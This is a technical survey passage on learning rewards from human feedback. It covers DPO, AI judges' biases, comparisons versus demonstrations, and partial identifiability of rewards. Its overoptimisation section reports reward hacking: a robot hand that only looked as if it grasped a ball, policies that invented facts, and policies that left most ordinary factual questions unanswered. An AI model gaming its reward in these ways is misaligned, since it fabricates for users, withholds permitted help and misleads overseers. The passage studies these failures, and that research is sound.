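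$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible answer, which is hopeless. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the training loss is

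$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The trained policy therefore still implies a reward for each answer, equal to $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability. If training at the fork with $\lambda = 1$ moves the policy from half and half to 73% for B, the implied reward is $\log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38$ for B and $\log(0.27/0.5) = -0.62$ for A. The gap is again 1 point. The individual rewards differ from −3.5 and −4.5, but comparisons never determined those values, since adding a constant to the rewards of all the answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

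Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as RLHF for summarisation, dialogue and controlling sentiment. Sun and van der Schaar report from later work that RLHF with a separate reward model can do better when carefully tuned, but that direct preference optimisation is easier to keep stable.

### Two options or every option

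Sun and van der Schaar class both methods as forms of IRL, because both infer an objective from human feedback. On the narrower definition, in which the evidence is demonstrations, they are close relatives. Maximum-entropy IRL and the Bradley-Terry model both fit a reward to choices under a softmax rule, and they differ in what the person is supposed to have chosen from. For trajectories with certain outcomes, the correspondence is exact:

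| | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | The one other trajectory on show | Every other possible trajectory |
| Probability of the choice | $\dfrac{\exp r(\tau)}{\exp r(\tau) + \exp r(\tau_2)}$ | $\dfrac{\exp r(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp r(\tau')}$ |
| Gradient, for a weighted sum of features | Features of the chosen trajectory, minus the model's average over the two | Features of the chosen trajectory, minus the model's average over all of them |

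At the fork there are only two routes, so a recorded trip and a stated preference have the same formula and leave the same line of possible weights. They differ greatly when there are many more options. A language model that picks from 50,000 word fragments can write about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 fragments. A person who compares two answers rejects only one of them, but treating a written answer as a demonstration under this model of choice means treating all the others as rejected.

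Fitting a reward to comparisons is much easier than IRL because the denominator has only two terms, so the program doesn't need planning or transition dynamics. IRL methods need backward passes, sampling or a classifier to deal with the full sum.

The unstated alternatives can also mislead an analyst. Suppose the city has opened a tunnel that drivers haven't heard of. An analyst who includes the tunnel in the choice set will conclude from the lack of trips through it that drivers dislike tunnels. A comparison between A and B provides no evidence about the tunnel, whether accurate or misleading. Only a pair that includes the tunnel can provide that.

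### Comparisons made by a model

Many comparisons now come from a language model instead of a person, while the rest of the method stays the same. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for instance, a judge model gives each answer a mark from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, following instructions, honesty and helpfulness, and the marks determine which answer counts as preferred.

Researchers commonly use comparisons made by AI models, but these have not replaced human comparisons everywhere. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that academic work finds AI-made comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert says models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations. The switch is happening because AI-made data is cheaper, and *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026)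 describes a growing reliance on AI preferences for this reason.

An AI judge's preferences may differ from people's. *Too Good to Be Real?* lists known biases towards longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from the judge's own model family. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges differed substantially from people on long answers with citations. In some cases the year of a cited source swayed the judges, and in others they penalised inconsistent citations differently than people did. Giving the judge access to the cited documents is one proposed remedy.

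Collecting more labels from an AI judge won't remove its bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the probability that a person prefers an answer and the probability that the judge does. If people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 30%, collecting a million AI labels will only give a very precise estimate of the 30%. The usual compromise is to collect a large set of AI labels and use a smaller set of human labels to correct it.

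### Disagreement and surface features

People also disagree with each other, but the Bradley-Terry model fits one reward to all their comparisons. Like the single set of weights for 25 taxi drivers, that reward may describe nobody's preferences if the group is divided.

Random error is much less of a problem than a real difference in taste. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added noise that reversed 33.6% of their labels, and true reward still improved with more data in roughly the same way. That result doesn't extend to disagreement between groups, which averaging doesn't remove.

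People can also judge only what they see. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a robot hand that learned from human comparisons to look as if it was grasping a ball. They had also seen trained language models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

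One response is to train reward models not to rely on known surface features, or to test whether they do. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes that some benchmarks for reward models now include pairs that set style against substance. But removing one feature may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length in direct preference optimisation didn't fix the wider problem of overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

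### When the policy finds the reward model's errors

That wider problem is *over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising after the policy's true quality has stopped improving. A reward model can cause this even if it correctly scores nearly every answer the starting model gives.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The learned reward is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant score. Suppose that score is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. Weakening the penalty $\lambda$ then has this effect:

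| Penalty weight | Share of the third answer | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly moves the policy from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Later, training moves the policy to the third answer, which was previously too rare for the error to matter.

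Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The team then optimised against them in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

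$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted its form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early: it limited how far the policy went without giving a better result at any distance.

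The gold model was a stand-in, so these curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Direct preference optimisation drops the reward model but is still prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits its win rates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the data ends.

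Later work shows that errors in a reward model vary in their effects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere does no harm, so an error matters only if it favours some behaviours over others. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, true reward levelled off instead of collapsing, though by the end of training 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in true reward. The KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had switched off in most of their runs, probably explains the plateau. When Wang and colleagues loosened the penalty, true reward fell more.

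The experiments used policies with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, but they show how closely a policy follows its reward model's particular errors. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons were equally accurate, and neither could check facts. One gave higher scores to answers with confident details. Policies trained on it invented facts about non-existent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, though the starting models already did so in 83% and 95%. The other gave higher scores to answers with signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Policies trained on this one invented facts in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training.

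Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the attainable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The formula also gives a rule for how hard to optimise: $K$ should grow in line with $\log M$, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one invites over-optimisation. In tests with labels from a 70-billion-parameter model, this curve fitted far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, the tests couldn't separate it from plain $\log M$.

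Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy usually produces. A less accurate model that separates those answers more clearly can improve the true reward faster.

The most direct remedy, which dates from 2017, is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wolf and colleagues in which each further round reduced over-optimisation, but by less than the round before. Other proposals average several reward models or penalise answers on which they disagree, but models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues tried random audits. For some answers, they replaced the learned reward with the true one and subtracted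 a fine if the learned reward had been much too high. For the same expected fine, frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Outside an experiment, the auditor has to be a better judge than the reward model, so for many tasks it still has to be a paid person.

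## How much each kind of human input reveals about the reward

A recorded trip and a stated preference fit the same softmax formula but differ in the options the analyst assumes the person had. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) pointed out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that this formula covers almost anything a person does around a robot, including pushing it, talking to it and switching it off. Researchers can therefore compare how much each kind of input narrows down the reward. They disagree about which kind does so most, largely because they assume different things about the people who supply the input.

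### Every input as a choice

The framework is called *reward-rational choice*. For each kind of input, the analyst has to name the choice set $\mathcal{C}$ and a *grounding function* $\psi$, which maps each option to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The grounding is there because a reward function gives numbers to trajectories, and a shove or a sentence isn't a trajectory. The person is then Boltzmann-rational over the grounded options:

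$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, E_{\tau\sim\psi(c)}[r(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\, E_{\tau\sim\psi(c')}[r(\tau)]\right)}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the person stops making mistakes and each input turns into a set of inequalities that the reward must satisfy:

| Input | Choice set | Grounding | Constraint if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself | It earns at least as much as every other trajectory |
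| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself | The preferred one earns at least as much as the other |
| Correction | Every push the person could give the robot | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to include the push | The bent trajectory earns at least as much as any other push would have produced |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned trajectory | Standing still from here earns at least as much as carrying on |
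| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | All trajectories that fit the instruction, equally likely | Their average reward is at least as high as under any other instruction |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer might have written | The behaviour it produces in the setting the designer had in mind | That behaviour earns at least as much as any other written reward would have produced |

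The last row is inverse reward design in its error-free form.

Adding a third road to the fork shows how much depends on the grounding. Route C is flat and takes 20 minutes, so under the weights estimated earlier it is worth −5, against −4.5 for A and −3.5 for B. A passenger in a self-driving car could say "take the quickest road", which means A, or "avoid the hill", which leaves B and C. B and C average 17 minutes, 7 more than A, so if a passenger who never errs says "avoid the hill", then $w_{\text{hill}} \ge 7\,w_{\text{time}}$. Picking B over A in a comparison would imply only $w_{\text{hill}} \ge 4\,w_{\text{time}}$. The bound of 7 holds only if the passenger expected the car to choose between B and C at random. If they assumed it would take the shorter one, the correct bound is 4.

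The framework also covers evidence that people give unintentionally. If a carpet in a home has no footprints, the residents have presumably been walking round it, and a robot can infer that it should too. Studies have found that people who give a robot a thumbs-down mean "worse than I expected", so Jeon and colleagues treat a thumbs-down as a choice of the trajectory that the person expected.

A program can combine different kinds of input by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate $\beta$ for each kind, if the inputs are independent given the reward. In a worked example with a robot arm, a written reward suited to two training set-ups still left many of 1,371 candidate weightings possible, and some of them sent the arm too close to a person or a table in other set-ups. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison removed every candidate that produced bad behaviour in the two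 test set-ups.

When people have several ways to control a robot, their choice of which one to use is also evidence about the reward. In one simulated grid, every available push would have sent the robot through lava, so the simulated person switched it off. A program that treated the unused pushes as rejected options became more confident that lava was bad. But the same inference led to high regret when the simulated person picked a control at random.

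### Five inputs or unlimited inputs

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, used the error-free version to compare four kinds of input. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each inequality then has the form $\theta\cdot(f(\tau^+)-f(\tau^-)) \ge 0$ and rules out half of all possible weights. The score for a set of inputs is the share of weights that remains, so a lower score means less ambiguity.

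In a small grid world with two features, five demonstrations left the fewest candidate reward weights, followed by five comparisons, five corrections and five uses of the off switch. With unlimited input, comparisons left the fewest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and the off switch.

The three-road fork shows why the order changes. A demonstration of B by someone who never errs implies that B beats A and that B beats C. However many times the person repeats it, there is no evidence about which of A and C is worse. A comparison covers one pair at a time, but it can be any pair. The shares below are of all the directions that the two weights can take together:

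| Input | What follows | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison (B over A) | $w_{\text{hill}} \ge 4\,w_{\text{time}}$ | 50% |
| One demonstration of B | also $w_{\text{time}} \ge 0$ | 3.9% |
| A thousand demonstrations of B | nothing more | 3.9% |
| All three comparisons | also $w_{\text{hill}} \le 10\,w_{\text{time}}$ | 2.3% |

The three comparisons together imply that a hill is as bad as 4 to 10 extra minutes, whereas no number of demonstrations would set an upper limit.

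In general, an error-free demonstration shows that one trajectory is better than all others from the same starting point. A correction can show which of two trajectories from the same starting point is better, even if both are poor, and a comparison can do this for any two trajectories. Switching the agent off compares one trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it gives no evidence about features that don't occur in that trajectory.

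In the limit, comparisons reveal at least as much about the reward as demonstrations do, because any inequality that a demonstration implies could also come from a comparison. To prove that comparisons reveal strictly more, Larian and colleagues assume that at least one ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, as with A and C. They also write that comparisons "overtake" demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their measurements demonstrations left the fewest weights at every budget from 1 to 20 inputs, and comparisons came close only from about 15.

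Those comparisons were random pairs, which seems to matter a good deal. Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on 25-by-25 grids with three features, but let the program choose each question to rule out as many rewards as possible. Demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards quickly and then stalled, and by the end of only ten inputs, comparisons had narrowed it further. In a set of grid worlds with lava, Larian and colleagues found that even off-switch stops by a simulated, error-free teacher taught the reward better than random comparisons did. The simulated stops cluster just before the lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

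Of the result's two assumptions, the linear reward matters little when the budget is unlimited, because every demonstration is a bundle of comparisons under any reward function. It matters more when the budget is small. With two weights, a ranking of A and B also gives information about C, because the roads share features. If the reward had a separate number for every trajectory, that ranking would give no information about C, and the number of comparisons needed would grow with the number of trajectories.

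The error-free teacher is a much bigger assumption. Someone who never errs takes B every time, so the thousandth demonstration adds no information. Boltzmann-rational drivers with $\beta = 1$ would take B on 63% of trips, A on 23% and C on 14%, so their demonstrations also rank A above C. Taking logarithms of the ratios gives $w_{\text{hill}} - 4\,w_{\text{time}} = 1$ and $10\,w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{hill}} = 0.5$, so $w_{\text{time}}$ is exactly 0.25 and $w_{\text{hill}}$ is exactly 2. With unlimited data from people who err in just the way the formula assumes, comparisons have no advantage at this fork. The claim that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations given unlimited data therefore depends on the teacher being perfect.

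### People who make more mistakes

When inputs are limited, mistakes instead make demonstrations less useful. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, calculated how much a program should expect to learn from the best available question of each kind, on 10-by-10 grids with four colours of tile. Demonstrations were the most informative when the simulated person was highly rational, but comparisons were the most informative when the person was erratic, even though $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of input.

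A simplified version of their explanation goes like this. A city has 20 roads. A driver likes one of four scenic roads 1 point more than all the others, and we don't know which of the four it is. Finding out would be worth 2 *bits*, where a bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. We can watch the driver choose among all 20 roads, or ask them to compare two of the scenic ones:

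| Rationality ($\beta$) | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

At $\beta = 1$ the driver usually takes one of the 16 dull roads, and we learn almost nothing from the trip. The comparison leaves those roads out. At $\beta = 5$ the driver nearly always takes the favourite, so one trip is almost enough to identify it, while the comparison has an even chance of being between two roads that the driver likes equally.

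Demonstrations don't necessarily reveal more than comparisons just because they involve more options. A comparison can give at most 1 bit, while a choice among 20 roads can give up to 4.3, but how close a real person gets to either limit depends on how well they can do the task. A program that chooses which input to request therefore needs a realistic $\beta$ for each kind, since people may compare well and demonstrate badly.

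### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

A common compromise is to use both demonstrations and comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposed DemPref, which runs Bayesian IRL on one or more demonstrations and uses the result as the prior for a series of comparisons. DemPref picks each pair of trajectories so that whichever one the person chooses, the answer will rule out many of the remaining rewards.

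They measured how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones, in three simulated tasks. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as this many comparisons alone:

| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |

A single demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved results on the landing task and the early part of the driving task, but worsened them on the robot arm task. Palan and colleagues attributed the worse arm results to the quality of the demonstrations, which were harder to produce for the arm. Three poor demonstrations led the program to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

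*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the method, proves that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields the most information. The intuition is that the program can use the demonstrations to choose its questions, but it can't control what people demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues' program, which could request either kind of input at each step, also requested demonstrations first and asked questions afterward.

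Ghosal and colleagues object to using this order as a general rule, because with an erratic demonstrator it may be better to ask for a comparison from the start. I don't think the two positions conflict. Demonstrations should come first if you are going to collect both, but whether a demonstration is worth collecting depends on the demonstrator.

A study with a physical robot arm supports combining demonstrations with comparisons, at least over using demonstrations alone. Fifteen people trained the arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and ordinary Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the robot trained with comparisons as better at the task and preferred that system (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. In many cases the robot trained on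 demonstrations alone didn't reach for the goal, and in several of these it had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. The study didn't test comparisons alone, so it doesn't show how much the single demonstration contributed.

### Six simulated kinds of input

The broadest experiment is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of input:

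- **Ratings:** a mark from 1 to 10 for a short segment of behaviour.
- **Comparisons:** a preference between two segments.
- **Demonstrations:** a segment produced by an expert agent.
- **Corrections:** an expert's improved version of a given segment.
- **Descriptions:** a reward value for a cluster of similar states and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences:** a preference between two such clusters.

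Six of the ten environments simulated walking, running or swimming bodies, one was a robot-arm task and three were driving tasks. Each kind of input covered 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters. The team trained a separate neural network reward model on each kind, then used these models to train new agents.

Without noise, every kind of input was competitive in at least one environment. In three environments, some of the learned rewards produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged ant, agents did much worse than with the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did better on the swimmer. Comparisons, the usual choice in practice, had no general advantage.

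Metz and colleagues then added random errors of roughly similar size to each kind of input. Rewards learned from descriptions lost the least correlation with the true reward, while those learned from ratings and comparisons lost more. The errors often harmed the agents less than the reward models, and moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially with corrections. This may be because noise mostly flips the labels of near-ties, which stops the model from fitting tiny differences.

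A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well an agent would perform. On the humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated weakly with the true reward, particularly those learned from demonstrations. On the ant, agents were mediocre despite a high correlation. The correlation was measured on recorded behaviour, but an agent in training soon reaches states that the recordings hardly cover.

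Comparisons held up relatively well with less data, while Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations do best on small budgets, but the two teams mean different things by a demonstration. Metz and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer each expert segment to one from a randomly acting agent. At the fork, that is like learning that Route B beats driving around aimlessly. This training gives the model a single, easy inequality and doesn't use most of what a demonstration implies about sensible alternatives.

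On the running cheetah, the average of all six reward models did as well as the best single kind of input, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. Corrections were the weakest kind on the cheetah, and in earlier trials on that task, combinations that left them out did better than those that included them.

### What the input costs people

The descriptions that did so well came from the true reward. A person would have to assign a number to a cluster of similar joint angles and speeds, which is the task that makes rewards hard to write by hand. Simulated people can always do this because the experimenter has given them a reward function. They also demonstrate exactly what they want, which real people may not do. Palan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively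 than they drive themselves. A simulated person can also say whether merging at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better, which Bıyık and colleagues give as an example of a question that is useless to ask a human.

Simulations also measure human input by the number of inputs, and 10,000 of one kind may take people far longer to provide than 10,000 of another. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair, so 10,000 comparisons would take between 8 and 14 hours.

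The few studies with people suggest that difficulty matters as much as time. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people for 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons each, in a session planned to last about 45 minutes. A demonstration took about four seconds, because the marker moved six times a second for at most 25 steps and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. People could take as long as they liked over a comparison. The demonstrations, though quicker, were much less reliable than the comparisons, which were nearly faultless. The researchers had designed the controls to produce this difference.

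In the robot-arm study, training took about 30 minutes of a person's time. People didn't find the mixed system significantly easier to use than demonstrations alone (p = 0.30), and several complained about waiting, since the program needed about 45 seconds to generate each question.

That delay changes the value of a demonstration. In the simulated tasks, one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. If each comparison takes 5 seconds, that is one or two minutes of work, so a demonstration that takes longer than that to set up and perform saves no time. If each comparison also involves a 45-second wait, the demonstration saves between 8 and 21 minutes. The method of Bıyık and colleagues accounts for this kind of burden and stops asking questions once the expected benefit of another answer no longer justifies it. Ghosal and colleagues left time and mental effort out of their calculations,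 so their results show which input is most informative per question, and the ranking per minute could be different.

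## Whether behaviour is enough to determine the reward

Some facts about a reward can't be learned from behaviour, however much of it is observed. Several reward functions may fit a person's behaviour equally well, even if a researcher has unlimited recordings and the person behaves exactly as the behavioural model assumes. This is called *partial identifiability*.

Trips through the fork with the hill left a line of possible weights, and a second fork picked out one point on that line. That worked because the reward had only two weights. If every action in every state can have its own reward, there are many more unknowns. Cao and colleagues count them. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function has $nk$ numbers. A policy has $k$ probabilities per state that must add up to 1, so it supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state.

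### People who always choose the best option

Optimal behaviour gives the least information about the reward. Any constant reward, including zero, fits it, and so does a reward of 1 for whatever the person did and 0 for everything else. It also doesn't determine the reward's scale, since someone who always picks a place worth 5 points over one worth 3 would do the same if the places were worth 500 and 300.

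Ties between options are one reason behaviour may not determine the reward. Skalse and Abate consider a person who sometimes takes each of the options tied for best. Any option this person never takes must be worse, so an all-zero reward is possible only if they take every option in every situation. Recordings of their behaviour then determine which policies are best, but not how the others rank. If the person instead breaks ties by habit, an option they never take may be as good as the one they do, so the recordings don't determine even which policies are best.

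### Moving reward from one step to another

People who follow a softmax rule reveal more, because the frequency of each choice shows how far apart the options are in value. This rules out the all-zero reward and fixes the scale, as long as the analyst knows $\beta$. The choice frequencies still don't show when along the way the person receives the reward.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, moves reward between steps. It is the shaping that AIRL handles with a separate term. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and let

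$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof that this leaves behaviour unchanged is short. As with AIRL's shaping term, the added amounts cancel to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over a whole trajectory. Every trajectory from a given state therefore loses the same amount, so

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Subtracting the same number from the value of every option in a state changes neither the best option nor the softmax probabilities. The argument also holds in the maximum causal entropy model, because $V(s)$ again falls by exactly $\Phi(s)$.

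For that model, Cao and colleagues proved that nothing else can vary if the reward depends on the state and action. Pick any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The $n$ unknowns are the values of the states. Behaviour shows which options are better in a given state, but not how good it is to be in that state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also undetermined on any set of actions the person takes with probability zero.

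### When the roads swap

Suppose the left road from a starting point leads to a beach worth 5 points, and the right road leads to a park worth 3. The trip is short, so ignore discounting. Here are two rewards that explain the same choices:

| | Left road | Right road | Beach | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination reward (the true one) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Road reward | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The road reward is the destination reward after shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to 5 at the beach, 3 at the park and 0 elsewhere. Under both rewards, a trip by the left road earns 5 and one by the right road earns 3, so a Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta=1$ goes left 88% of the time.

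If the roads are swapped, so that left leads to the park and right to the beach, the true reward is 5 for the right road and 3 for the left. The road reward is still higher for the left road, so an agent trained on it has a regret of 2 points per trip. A learned reward could also divide the credit between the roads and the places. An agent trained on that reward would take the better road only if less than half of the 2-point difference were assigned to the roads.

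Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, which may seem to contradict this example. The difference is in how the reward is stored. The shaping formula above contains the state the driver actually reaches, and the proof made no use of transition probabilities. It pays 5 for moving to the beach by whichever road goes there, so after the swap it pays 3 for the left road and the driver correctly goes right. A reward for states and actions contains an average over the old destinations instead:

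$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Rawat and Rust point out that this averaged form preserves behaviour only under the original $P$. Under new dynamics, an averaged term leaves softmax behaviour unchanged only when the same numbers are also a shaping term there, possibly with a different potential. Raising both roads by 1 point and lowering both places by 1 meets this condition, but giving 5 for left and 3 for right does not. Neither form generally preserves behaviour under a new discount factor, since the terms cancel only if the $\gamma$ in the formula is the one the agent uses.

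Letting the learned reward depend on the destination doesn't solve the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022) point out that behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for a transition that can't happen. Before the swap, nobody could take the left road and arrive at the park, so a learner could assign that transition any reward.

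### What each behavioural model leaves open

Actions with uncertain outcomes add one more ambiguity. Suppose a road ends at a café half the time and at a garage the other half. Rewards of 4 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 6 and 0, so a person who cares about averages behaves identically under both. If the road later always led to the café, it would be worth 4 under one reward and 6 under the other. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution* and use it in their classification:

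| How the person behaves | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What the recordings determine in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimally, breaking ties in some unknown way | Any that keep the observed options among the best, including a change to all zeros | Not even the best policies |
| Optimally, using every tied option | Any that keep exactly the same options best | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the rest |
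| Boltzmann-rationally | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| By maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

The last column holds only for the environment in the recordings. Skalse and Abate proved that if the new dynamics differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as their measure of distance allows. The rewards can differ greatly even when the change in dynamics is small. For example, if the café is worth 1,000 and the garage −994, the road's average reward is 3 at 50:50 odds, but about 23 if the odds shift to 51:49 in favour of the café.

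The theorem is about what can be guaranteed, and it allows absurd rewards like that one. Restricting the reward to a few sensible features usually rules them out, which is one reason IRL can transfer better in practice than you would expect from the theorem.

Changing the discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose one road gives a reward of 8 immediately and another gives 10 a step later. With $\gamma=0.9$, the delayed reward is worth 9, so the driver takes the second road. An immediate reward of 9 on that road would explain the choice equally well. With $\gamma=0.5$, the delayed reward is worth only 5 and the driver should switch to the first road, but an agent that had learned the immediate reward of 9 would stay on the second because 9 is still more than 8.

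### Watching one person in several environments

Recordings from before and after the road swap would distinguish the two rewards. Drivers with the destination reward go left 88% of the time before the swap and 12% after it, so the road they prefer is worth 2 points more each time. If the roads themselves carried different rewards, that difference would favour the same road both times, making the two margins unequal.

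Observing drivers with a different discount factor also helps to tell the two rewards apart. With the destination reward, drivers go left 86% of the time at $\gamma=0.9$ and 73% at $\gamma=0.5$, because they reach the beach or the park one step later and so discount its reward. A road reward fitted to the first group predicts 86% for both groups, because drivers receive it immediately.

Cao and colleagues proved the general result for the maximum causal entropy model: the behaviour of two people with the same reward determines it up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the difference is not enough if shaping with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one.

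By that standard the road swap isn't enough. It shows that the two roads have equal rewards and that the beach's reward is 2 higher than the park's, but subtracting a point from both places and adding it to both roads would change no choice in either environment. This ambiguity doesn't affect planning in these two environments, though it might matter in a third where the driver could stay at home. Cao and colleagues also warn that when the environments are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the calculated reward. Full recovery isn't always necessary, however. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 result by Rolland and colleagues that gives a condition on the training environments' transition matrices under which the learned reward transfers even though part of it stays unknown.

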